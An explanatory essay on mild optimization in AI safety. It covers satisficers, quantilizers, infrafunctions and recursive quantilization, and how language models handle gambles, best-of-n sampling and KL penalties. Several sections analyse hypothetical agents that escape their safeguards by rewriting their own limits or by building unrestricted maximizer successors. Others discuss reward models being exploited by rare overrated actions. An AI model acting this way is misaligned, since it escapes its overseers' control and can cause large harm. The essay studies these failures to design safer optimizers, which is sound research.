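A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that, instead of changing itself, a satisficer could build a separate maximizer to gather resources, and that the maximizer might keep going after the satisficer was satisfied. According to an article on mild optimization at GreaterWrong, an agent could also maximize in many smaller steps of its reasoning, where taking the highest-ranking solution is as easy as taking a random good one.

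A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case where the satisficer has to change. Sally the Satisficer has a threshold of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally takes the first prize that reaches her threshold, so she would accept the 9. Before the toss, her expected total is

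½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. So becoming a maximizer reaches the threshold, and staying as she is doesn't.

But Sally doesn't have to become a maximizer. If she raised her threshold to 10, she would turn down the 9 and expect 9 paperclips before the toss, just as a maximizer would. Or she could keep her threshold and commit to refusing the first prize, as a resolute chooser would. Another commenter notes that a satisficer using updateless decision theory chooses whole strategies, so it never needs to rewrite itself. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. It does on Sally's show, where only one strategy reaches the threshold, but when several do, it can choose among them by its usual rule.

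Sally's threshold also matters, because she has a reason to change only if it is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. At 8.5 or below, she meets it without changing. Above 9, nothing she could become would meet it, and the definition doesn't specify what she does then.

A satisficer is also easy to exploit, up to a point. If Sally has 12 paperclips and somebody asks for 3 of them in return for nothing, her rule allows her to give them up because 9 is still acceptable. The exploiter can't take her below 9. A maximizer would refuse, but Sally has no reason to mind losses that leave her with at least 9, so they don't push her toward maximizing.

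### Caps and ranges

Some readers of Armstrong's post thought he had defined satisficers badly. One suggested an agent that maximizes expected utility but gains no utility from paperclips beyond the ninth. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. The capped agent would much rather have nine for certain.

However, an agent with capped utility is still a maximizer and may go to extremes. The GreaterWrong article gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if it paints at least one car pink and 0 otherwise. The AI prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it might use all the energy it can reach to raise its chance slightly. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success, it can stop early, but extreme plans are still acceptable, and so is building a maximizer.

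Another reader suggested a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent strictly prefers not to become a paperclip maximizer, because that would push the expected number far above 11. Armstrong replied that the agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. That would be right if the score applied to the number of paperclips produced, but it applies to the expected number, and the agent violates independence. It prefers 10 paperclips for sure to 20 for sure. If each option is replaced by a 50% chance of that many paperclips and a 50% chance of none, the expected numbers become 5 and 10, and its preference reverses.

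So here, violating independence keeps the agent from becoming a maximizer of its own goal. It doesn't rule out every dangerous successor, since the agent would accept one that makes ten paperclips and uses everything else to maximize something different. SatisfIA's *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes an ongoing project on related agents, which fulfil goals stated as constraints instead of maximizing an objective.

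It is also hard to make a satisficer stay satisfied. A reply in the thread points out that if we forbid it from ever letting its expected utility fall below the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it got there, because its expectations can't fall without new information.

### How often a quantilizer builds a maximizer

Suppose the actions that build a maximizer have a total base probability of b, and the quantilizer ranks them above all others. Since it samples from the top fraction q, it builds a maximizer with probability b/q, or for certain if b is at least q. Armstrong's inequality suggests that the quantilizer will often rank these actions highest if the maximizer would share its utility function and be easy to build.

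The table shows what this means for q = 0.01, with a fresh and independent draw for each choice.

| Base probability b | Quantilizer, one choice | Quantilizer, 10,000 choices | Base distribution, 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Certain | Certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Almost certain | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01% |
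| 0 | Never | Never | Never |

If b is one in a million, each choice carries a risk of only 1 in 10,000, but the total risk passes 50% after about 6,900 choices. Building a maximizer once is enough, since the maximizer has no reason to return control to the quantilizer. A quantilizer may therefore be fairly safe if it makes only a few choices, but not if it runs for years.

If a maximizer takes several steps to build, drawing a whole policy is safer than drawing afresh at each step, as with the five-step harm described earlier. But drawing whole policies doesn't help against a maximizer that takes only one action to build. Over 10,000 choices, about 1% of the policies in the base distribution include that action. If those policies all rank above the rest, they fill nearly the whole top 1%, and the quantilizer builds a maximizer with a probability of about 99.5%, compared with 63% when it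 draws afresh at each step.

If b is zero, the quantilizer never builds a maximizer, but b has to cover every route, including starting a program that trains another program or hiring somebody to write one. One participant in the discussion of *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* suggested that a base distribution copied from people wouldn't include ceasing to be a quantilizer, because people aren't quantilizers. Such a distribution could still include creating a successor, which may not be rare if the people are programmers.

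Designers could try to remove such actions, but they would need to recognize them. According to the GreaterWrong article, even a thermostat pushes part of its surroundings toward a particular state, so it isn't obvious where ordinary tools end and optimizers begin. Testing is also slow. To be 95% confident that b is below one in a million, someone would have to watch about three million independent choices from the base distribution without seeing such an action.

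According to the same article, the most important idea in quantilizing is that a quantilizer is less willing to become a maximizer than to remain a quantilizer. The version it describes avoids steering toward any outcome that would be very unlikely if the agent did nothing, however good the outcome looks. A universe full of pink cars is such an outcome, so this version has a reason not to produce one, whether by itself or through a successor. A quantilizer that only limits the probabilities of its own actions lacks this protection, because it treats "build a maximizer" like any other action and ignores how unusual the results would be.

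### The argument against randomizing

There is a general reason to expect agents to stop choosing at random. An expected utility maximizer values a random mixture of actions at the average of their expected utilities, which can't be higher than the highest of them. So a mixture can be a best choice only if every action in it is also a best choice, and then the agent loses nothing by picking just one. If some actions in the mixture are worse than others, the agent gains by dropping them. In the trading example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would earn nearly $4,600 more per trade, judged by its own utility function, if it exploited the fault in the exchange every time.

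This is a problem for a quantilizer that is a maximizer with a limited set of lotteries. It ranks a future without the limit above a future with it, and only the limit prevents it from acting on this ranking. The limit applies to removing the limit as it does to any other action, so the agent removes it with probability b/q instead of 1. If the agent can revise its own code in some way that doesn't go through the random draw, nothing prevents it from removing the limit.

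*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, which Alex Appel published in 2023 under the name Diffractor, presents this argument as the standard objection. If the argument held for every agent, any safety design that relies on random choice would fail once the agent was clever enough to rewrite itself. Appel replies that it holds only for agents whose goal is a utility function.

### Agents that prefer to keep randomizing

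An agent whose goal is an infrafunction judges each lottery by its worst case, so it can score a mixture higher than any of its components. For example, the agent that tosses a coin between two $10 actions would expect to lose $1 by rewriting itself to always take the same one.

The same thing happens in the trading example, where the agent believes that its average error is at most $10. Exploiting the fault is so rare in the base distribution that the error on that action could be as much as $100,000. A successor that always exploits the fault therefore scores $5,000 − $100,000 = −$95,000, while the quantilizer with q = 0.05 scores $309. The agent keeps randomizing because the successor scores worse by the agent's own standard.

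That covers one choice, but an agent that acts over time also learns, and it might decide after some observation that it would do better with a different goal. Appel's dynamic consistency theorem rules this out if the agent updates its infrafunction in the right way. The theorem applies to any model of the environment, any history the agent might observe, and any fixed plan for what the agent does if it observes something else. After that history, using the updated infrafunction leads to an overall policy at least as good, judged from the start, as using any other infrafunction. Ordinary utility functions count as infrafunctions, so the agent never expects to gain by turning into a maximizer of one.

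The update works on each utility function in the set:

1. Restrict the function to what can still happen after the history.
2. Scale it down by the probability of the history.
3. Add a constant equal to what the function gets, on average, from the branches that didn't occur.

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest minimum value across these updated functions. The update has to account for what the agent would have done elsewhere because of the constant in the last step.

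Suppose Machina's mother, who has one treat and two children, judges each policy by the lower of the two children's chances of getting the treat. Her rule is an infrafunction with two utility functions, one for each child. She has planned to give the treat to Benjamin if a coin lands tails, and it lands heads.

| What she does after heads | Lower chance, looking only ahead | Lower chance, counting tails |
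|---|---|---|
| Gives the treat to Abigail | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses the coin again | 50% | 25% |
| Gives the treat to Benjamin | 0% | 0% |

If she looks only ahead after the coin lands heads, another toss seems best, but it would give Benjamin a 75% chance overall and Abigail only 25%. If she counts what would have happened on tails, Benjamin has already had his 50% chance, so she can ignore his function and give Abigail the treat. With a different plan for tails, the best choice after heads would be different.

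In general, the agent can concentrate on the utility functions that do badly in other branches and neglect those that already do well there, as long as it doesn't act disastrously by their standards. Appel admits that needing to know about the other branches is an undesirable feature of the update. The agent gives up separability, as a resolute chooser does, and it must keep a record of its whole policy or be able to reconstruct it. If it loses that record and looks only ahead, a dealer who sells extra tosses can exploit it again.

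The theorem shows only that no other score does better, so a successor that does equally well is still acceptable. Yudkowsky's reflective stability is stricter, but the difference is harmless if the successor is, say, a lookup table that carries out the same random policy. A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares goals the agent might use for its own later choices, and assumes that the set of possible utility functions is right.

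### Gillen's objection

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, raised both points in the comments. He likes infrafunctions as a way to describe the goals of mild optimizers, but he thinks the dynamic consistency theorem has little to do with reflective stability. He defines reflective stability by whether an agent would ever follow a plan that gets around its safeguards indirectly, for example by building an optimizer that doesn't randomize. He argues that the assumed limit on the average error already settles that question.

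He reasons that if the limit is true, an ordinary quantilizer is stable without infrafunctions. If a policy builds an optimizer that does great harm, the quantilizer's utility function is badly wrong about that policy. If the average error under the base distribution is small, the policy must have a very low base probability, so the quantilizer will rarely choose it. An agent that acts in many steps gets the same protection if it carries out a whole-policy draw one step at a time.

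But the limit may be wrong. Suppose one in ten of the human traders now hands the account over to software that maximizes profit, and the software always exploits the fault. The agent still believes that its average error is at most $10. Handing over the account every time makes that action ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the penalty is 10 × $10 = $100, and the score is 5,000 − 100 = $4,900. No other option scores as high, so the agent hands over the account every time and causes $100,000 of damage per trade. Its worst-case reasoning doesn't prevent this because the penalty is calculated from the false limit.

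The true average error in this example is about $10,000. If the designers had given the agent this figure, it would have judged every departure from the base distribution too risky and imitated the traders, so it would still have handed over the account one time in ten. No value of q makes the agent safe once the base distribution contains enough optimizers.

Gillen expects real base distributions to have this problem. The usual way to achieve something difficult is to create a new optimization process, and such processes don't inherit the safeguards of the agent that creates them. A simple distribution over policies doesn't clearly separate the policies that create optimizers from the rest. So he thinks the top of the ranking always has a region where most of the probability belongs to policies that create an optimizer. If q is small enough to select only from that region, b/q is close to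 1. This makes lowering q dangerous in a way that the trading example, with its single fault, doesn't show.

The objection's strength depends on the base distribution. It applies most clearly to a broad, largely unfiltered distribution over possible programs. Another commenter had in mind a record of what people do in some narrow setting, such as through a particular user interface, in which case b could be tiny. Gillen answered that limiting the agent to such behaviour would probably restrict its abilities too much. That seems right for an agent meant to do what no human can, but less so for one that only has to do routine work reliably.

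To fix this, he suggests drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar actions and situations. When a plan crosses a boundary, the agent lowers its worst-case estimate of the outcome. He thinks infrafunctions are useful here because they can store many such boundaries more conveniently than a base distribution can. Boundaries around situations also cover what a successor does, since the agent sees that building it would lead to an unfamiliar situation. An agent that reasons this way would tend to build successors that randomize as it does.

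The repair has a drawback that Gillen doesn't think designers can avoid. If the agent avoids unfamiliar situations no matter who causes them, it has a reason to stop people from causing them too. An agent concerned only with its own policy has no such reason, but it also has less protection against what its successors do.

### Setting q from evidence

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Gillen had earlier proposed a way to choose q. Designers would measure how reliable the agent's estimate of human values is and let that determine how hard the agent optimizes, rather than picking a number by hand. They could test the estimate on examples that weren't used to train it and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on its average error in normal situations. The agent would then pick the distribution over policies with the best worst case, given that limit.

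If the limit is on the average size of the error, as Taylor's is, the best distribution is always a quantilizer. Gillen's limit is on how much probability the estimate gives to the true values, and the best distribution under it sometimes leaves out the top of the ranking as well as the bottom. Gillen notes that provable limits tend to be loose. In one case he cites, the limit on the error rate of a program that recognizes handwritten digits was about 16%, while the estimated true rate was 1.8%. A loose limit makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

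Gillen's later objection to Appel also applies to this method. The tests measure average error over normal situations, so they can easily miss a kind of plan that appears once in a million cases. A commenter also pointed out that almost any sensible way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst case. Showing that some set of utility functions would justify a design is therefore weak support for it, unless that set matches the errors the agent is likely to make.

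Another commenter worried that the people in charge will always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly harder, and may notice only afterwards that they have gone too far. Gillen hopes that a value of q derived from evidence will be less tempting to adjust than one chosen by hand. He doesn't expect soft optimization to remain safe indefinitely. He would use the first advanced AI built this way to help find a more permanent solution and then, under human supervision, to build a more powerful successor.

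### Quantilizers that choose quantilizers

Abram Demski's recursive quantilization makes building a successor part of the design. Demski proposed it in a 2018 post listed by GreaterWrong and revised it in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. A quantilizer needs a trustworthy utility function and a safe base distribution, but nobody knows how to write down either. A machine could learn them, but learning means searching through possibilities, and a powerful search is what the quantilizer was supposed to avoid, so Demski quantilizes the search as well.

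The things to choose between are question-answering systems. Each can answer ordinary questions, but people can also ask it for a way to score other systems, or for a safe distribution over them. The process runs in rounds:

1. People supply a first scoring rule and a first safe distribution over systems.
2. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution over systems.
3. The process draws two systems independently from the result. One supplies the next scoring rule and the other the next safe distribution.
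4. A quantilizer runs again with these, and the rounds continue until another one changes nothing.

No system evaluates itself. Human feedback always shapes the first round, and later systems can interpret the same feedback less literally. Demski hoped this design would let the machine improve its own reasoning without ever fully optimizing a flawed goal, but by the end of the post he suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

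His first doubt is that the guarantee may weaken with each successor. If the safe distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round of quantilizing can raise it to c/q. The next round starts from systems that may carry this higher risk, and can raise it again. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, the limit is 1 in 100,000 after one round and reaches 100% after six. The same calculation applies to a quantilizer that draws afresh at every step.

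The risk needn't grow like this if each generation gets better at recognizing catastrophes. If every round carried half the risk of the one before, the total over all rounds couldn't exceed twice the risk of the first, or 1 in 50,000 in this example. A comment under the post proposes requiring each new system to be a close variant of the current one, to improve on all its predecessors, and perhaps to halve the chance of catastrophe. The process would stop if it couldn't find such a system. But the earlier systems estimate the risk of the later ones, so one bad early estimate could compromise every system after it.

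Demski also worries that random choices will gradually change what the systems value. If a draw produces a poor scoring rule, that rule helps select the next system, which then supplies a poor scoring rule or distribution, and nothing necessarily corrects the error. He suspects that for every system with good values, many others have values that are equally coherent but wrong. If the wrong ones make up more than q of the safe distribution, the limit c/q is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

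The chain may also be exploitable. Each round rebuilds its idea of good reasoning from the previous round's principles, and Demski sees no guarantee against a Dutch book across rounds. If one round preferred X to Y and the next preferred Y to X, a dealer could charge each of them for a swap, as he could with a naive chooser. This would not work on two rounds with the same preferences, even if both had the wrong values.

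A critic in the discussion thinks the design tries to pass on too much. Each system could pass on one simpler property, such as returning to a safe default policy outside a list of approved situations, instead of having to get human values right at every level. People could extend the list as they gained confidence. The agent would fail at some tasks because the list was too short, but if building a successor wasn't on it, the agent wouldn't build one, however highly its utility function ranked doing so. It would still have to recognize when an ordinary-looking action amounted to building a successor.

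## Language models as gamblers and as approximate quantilizers

Nobody designed language models to satisfy or violate the independence axiom, so researchers have to offer them gambles to find out whether they satisfy it. Developers also already use something like a quantilizer with these models. They often have a model draw several answers and keep the one that scores highest, which limits how far the result can stray from what the model normally writes.

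### Allais choices

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, an early study, gave the Allais problem to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. The model violated independence, but in the opposite direction from people. Puutio and Do tried Allais-type lotteries on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek and found an average violation rate of 36%, which they consider close to the human rate. Their 1,600 answers covered four different tests, so if the answers were divided evenly, each model gave only 100 on independence.

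Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models that answer at once with models that first write out their reasoning. To test independence, they asked each model to choose between two lotteries, and then between mixtures of each with a third. Their sample prompt tells the model to maximize its money and offers two options:

- a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10
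- a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10

The reasoning models complied with the axioms more often. But someone who makes the Allais choices would also answer this sample question correctly, since the first option is never worse than the second. A wrong answer probably comes from misreading the question.

Their other experiments are more informative about the Allais pattern. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, no goal and offered it a choice between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning on, it switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff overtook the sure sum. An agent that always takes the higher average would choose Gambles 2 and 4 from Allais's four, which satisfies independence. But the chances of winning in this experiment ran only from 30% to 70%, while Allais's example depends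 on a 1% chance of getting nothing.

Larger models behave similarly. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 chose a gamble over a sure sum in at least 94% of trials when the gamble had the higher average payoff, and in at most 10% when it had the lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the averages less closely, at 83.5% and 10.8%. The older GPT-4o-mini took more than half of the gambles with the lower average. When the averages were equal, most models preferred the sure sum. This preference could produce Allais choices between options of nearly equal value, but in Allais's own example Gamble 2 pays $390,000 more on average than Gamble 1.

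*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds a similar split among seven open models. When the prompt stated the probabilities, the four reasoning models' choices correlated with one another at 0.98 or higher, and correlated strongly with those of an agent that maximizes its average payoff.

An agent can satisfy independence without maximizing money, so *Utility Engineering* (2025) infers a utility for each outcome and each lottery from a model's choices. It then checks whether a lottery's utility equals the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The gap between the two shrinks as models get larger. Violating independence would create a gap, but so would careless answers, so the trend may mean that larger models make fewer mistakes.

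However, Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, finds that models, including reasoning models, often take more risk when a scenario is about losses, as people do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which covers GPT-4 and other models of its generation, more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Neither result concerns independence directly, but both suggest that a model that calculates well when given a bare gamble may choose differently when the gamble is part of a story. Newer models probably violate independence less when the prompt states the numbers, though nobody seems to have run a large Allais test on them.

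### Random answers and similar axioms

A violation rate like 36% is hard to interpret because language models usually answer with some randomness. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that the usual test, which compares two choices, is biased against expected utility theory when choices are random.

Suppose a model takes the safer option 80% of the time in one pair of gambles and 60% of the time in a version with scaled-down probabilities. The rate may fall simply because the scaling brings the two options closer in value. If the answers are independent, the model shows the Allais pattern 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time and the reverse pattern 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. So 44% of its paired answers violate the independence axiom, although it leans toward the safer option in both pairs.

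Even a steady Allais pattern doesn't show which axiom has failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's explanation, in which the chooser can't compare some of the options but doesn't violate independence.

The independence axiom is also easy to confuse with independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option to a menu shouldn't change the preference between the first two. An agent can satisfy that axiom and still make the Allais choices, which violate the independence axiom. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that "independence of irrelevant alternatives" was the axiom its models satisfied least. *STEER* (2024), a benchmark of economic reasoning, conflates the two axioms by defining independence over lotteries as consistency "regardless of the presence of other alternatives".

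### Could a model lose money?

No experiment seems to have put a language model through a money pump that exploits violations of independence, in which the model would pay a dealer to prevent a later offer. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites findings that language models are vulnerable to Dutch books and money pumps, but a money pump can also exploit circular preferences. The closest experiments measure how much a dealer could win if a model traded on its answers.

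*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to land in various ranges, and treated each answer as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the return lands in that range. In one case the answers were 40% for a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% for a rise of up to one standard deviation, and 81.67% for either. A dealer could buy the two separate bets for 78.33 cents, sell the combined bet for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.3 cents whatever the stock did.

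The largest guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. These inconsistencies concern probabilities, so a model's probabilities could be fully consistent and it could still make the Allais choices that violate the independence axiom.

Predictions can also be inconsistent over time. If a model's present forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it expects to make after learning more, a dealer can arrange bets before and after the news. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest sure loss as a share of the model's starting wealth,

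D/(1 + D),

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event. With D = 0.1, the dealer can take about 9%. The formula assumes that the model accepts every bet it regards as fair, up to a limit on what it can owe.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any next-word predictor must have incoherent probabilities and circular preferences, so somebody could always exploit it. Even if that is right, the loss may be very small, as it was for GPT-OSS-120B.

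A model can also lose when its choices between gambles disagree with the prices it puts on them. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong post, tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 with 25,920 calls. In separate sessions, each model chose between two gambles and named a selling price for each. The choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Randomness in the answers doesn't explain most of this, because pairing the answers at the highest settings to minimise disagreement would still leave 27.1%.

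Suppose a model owns gamble B, prefers gamble A, but prices A at $230 and B at $270. A dealer could trade it A for B, buy A back for $230, and sell it B for $270. The model would own B again and be $40 poorer. This assumes the model would buy at its selling price and wouldn't notice the pattern. The study included no trades, and the sessions shared no memory.

Anyone who can write in the prompt may have an easier way to exploit a model. Tak and colleagues found that models told to act mildly afraid never gambled, while Qwen3-4B, when told to act angry, took gambles whose average payoff was below the sure sum. A dealer who could tell a model to act angry and then afraid could sell it a gamble for more than it was worth and buy it back for less.

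In the same experiments, most models almost always preferred an urn with known contents to one with an unknown mix. Elga and Gustafsson's pump for ambiguity-averse agents requires an agent to prefer the known urn whichever colour it bets on, but the models only bet on red. A model that expected few red balls in the unknown urn would also have preferred the known one.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* that models trading with each other in simulated markets mostly priced an asset near its fundamental value. This gives some reason to expect sensible trading, but no dealer in those markets was trying to exploit a known inconsistency.

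### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n independent answers to the same prompt. A second program, called a reward model, scores each answer by estimating how good it is, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

No answer can become more than n times as likely as before. Suppose the language model gives answer a with probability D(a). Best-of-n can return a only if at least one of the draws produces it, and the probability of that is at most

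D(a) + D(a) + … + D(a) = nD(a).

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit, so its guarantee on hidden costs also applies to best-of-n. Unlike the quantilizer, though, best-of-n can return something from outside the top 1/n. With n = 10, this happens when all ten draws fall outside the top tenth, which has probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The trading program from earlier, whose base distribution exploits a fault in the exchange once in 10,000 choices, shows what this costs.

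| Method | Average profit | Average damage | Profit less damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the traders | $90 | $10 | $80 |
| Best-of-10 | $363 | $100 | $263 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | $405 | $100 | $305 |
| Best-of-100 | $544 | $995 | −$451 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | $545 | $1,000 | −$455 |

Best-of-10 does about as much damage as the matching quantilizer and scores about 10% lower, as we would expect from Taylor's proof that no rule with the same guarantee scores higher than the quantilizer. But best-of-10 is easier to run, because it only requires comparing ten answers, without finding where the top tenth begins.

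Best-of-n, like a quantilizer, uses only the ranking of the answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. But when developers train a language model on the rewards, such a reward model can give worse results than a less accurate one.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

Developers who train on rewards usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let w(a) be the new probability of an answer divided by its base probability. The main methods restrict this ratio differently:

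- Best-of-n and quantilizers limit its largest value.
- A KL penalty grows with the average of log w(a) over the new model's answers.
- A chi-squared penalty grows with the average of w(a) itself over the new model's answers.

An average can stay low even when the largest ratio is very large. For example, training might raise the probability of one harmful answer to 1% without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers.

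| Base probability of the harmful answer | Largest ratio | KL divergence | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.08 | 101 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 billion | 0.22 | 100 million |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3, ten times that in the last row, but it gives the one-in-a-trillion answer at most once in 100 billion tries. So a low KL divergence doesn't protect against a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates.

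In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this problem for heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. A model can then reach any measured reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, yet be no better than it. The reward models they tested seemed to have lighter-tailed errors.

For small changes, the KL penalty and half the chi-squared divergence are nearly equal, so we can compare them at the same strength. Suppose the trading program maximizes its average profit minus $500 times one of these penalties. With the KL penalty, the program multiplies each action's base probability by e^(profit/$500), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Exploiting the fault earns $5,000, so its multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the program exploits it 64% of the time.

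With the chi-squared penalty, the multiplier grows only in proportion to the profit above some cutoff, which is the rule that the Ball Theorem gives for p = 2. The program then exploits the fault 0.11% of the time, about as often as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But the rule is still sensitive to the size of the reward. If the fault earned $5 million, the program would exploit it almost every time, whereas the quantilizer would still do so once in a thousand choices.

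In 2024, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues gave a guarantee for chi-squared penalties that holds if the measured reward and the true reward are positively correlated under the base policy. The trading program doesn't meet this condition, because its one disastrous action makes profit slightly negatively correlated (−0.13) with profit minus damage. With a chi-squared penalty of any finite strength, the program does worse than the human traders. A well-chosen quantilizer still does better than the traders, so limiting the largest probability ratio can help even when a chi-squared penalty doesn't.

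All of these methods also depend on a safe base model. Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained to imitate a trusted person still gives some probability to actions the person would never take, especially in unfamiliar situations. Training on a reward can then steer the model toward those actions, so it can behave very differently from the person while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small.

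### What happens as n grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how well best-of-n does when the reward model is imperfect. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's answers. If a new policy's average ratio is C, its average error is at most

ε × √C.

For best-of-n, C is at most n, so this limit grows like √n. A larger n also makes the draws more likely to include a good answer. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects into a limit on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy, and this combined limit first falls and then rises as n grows. They also prove that the loss at large n does occur in some cases.

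The best n depends on quantities the developer may not know, such as the reward model's error on a particular prompt. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing ε a thousandfold would reduce the shortfall only a hundredfold.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates the result of a chi-squared penalty without retraining the language model. It works in three steps:

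1. Draw n answers and use their scores to estimate the cutoff.
2. Go through a set of draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or an extra draw if none is accepted.

A separate setting determines how cautious the method is, so a larger n mainly makes the approximation more accurate. If this setting matches the reward model's true error, the worst-case shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε, which is the best any method can achieve in the paper's framework.

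To test this, they generated 20,000 answers per prompt and resampled from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, Phi-3-Mini, at n = 8,192. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones. The MMLU results cover only its mathematics and chemistry questions. The reward models had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

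| Task | Small reward model, best-of-n | Small reward model, pessimism | Large reward model, best-of-n | Large reward model, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU | −5.6% | −0.7% | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| MATH | +3.3% | +3.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With the small reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n improved accuracy at first, but by n = 8,192 it did worse than a single draw. With the large reward model, it still gave a clear gain at the same n, so a large n isn't harmful in itself. Many of the differences between best-of-n and pessimism are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose its best caution setting for each case but fixed n for best-of-n. They suspect that best-of-n did well because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and under their theory, best-of-n should be nearly optimal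 in that case.

The decline can begin much earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Yann Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n got worse once n passed 16. In that work, 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, according to research cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). That paper proposes another form of pessimism that leaves the reward model unchanged.

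### Who turns up the pressure

In all these cases, developers or experimenters decided how strongly the model was pushed to maximize. A language model that only answers prompts can't increase n or weaken the penalty used in its training. Huang and colleagues chose n = 8,192. Qwen3-4B's choices moved toward the highest average when experimenters turned reasoning on. The model worked out the averages and followed them without being told to, but how it reasons under a given setting doesn't show that it would choose to become a maximizer.

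Computing time limits how far developers will raise n. Each extra answer takes more of it, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each one adds less benefit. But developers can avoid generating n candidates every time by training the model to imitate its own best-of-n answers and using the result as the next base model. With n = 16, one round makes an answer at most 16 times as likely as under the original base model, but four rounds can make it 16⁴ = 65,536 times as likely, which removes most of the original guarantee even though n stayed small.

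There is little evidence about what models would choose for themselves. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test in which a model compares pairs of cards from a game. If its answers form a cycle, the experimenter asks whether it wants to change its preferences to remove the cycle. But a model could remove every cycle and still make Allais choices, and it could say it wants to change without changing. A more relevant test would show a model its own Allais choices, let it edit the instructions it will follow later, and see whether it adopted expected utility maximization or only committed itself to a plan.
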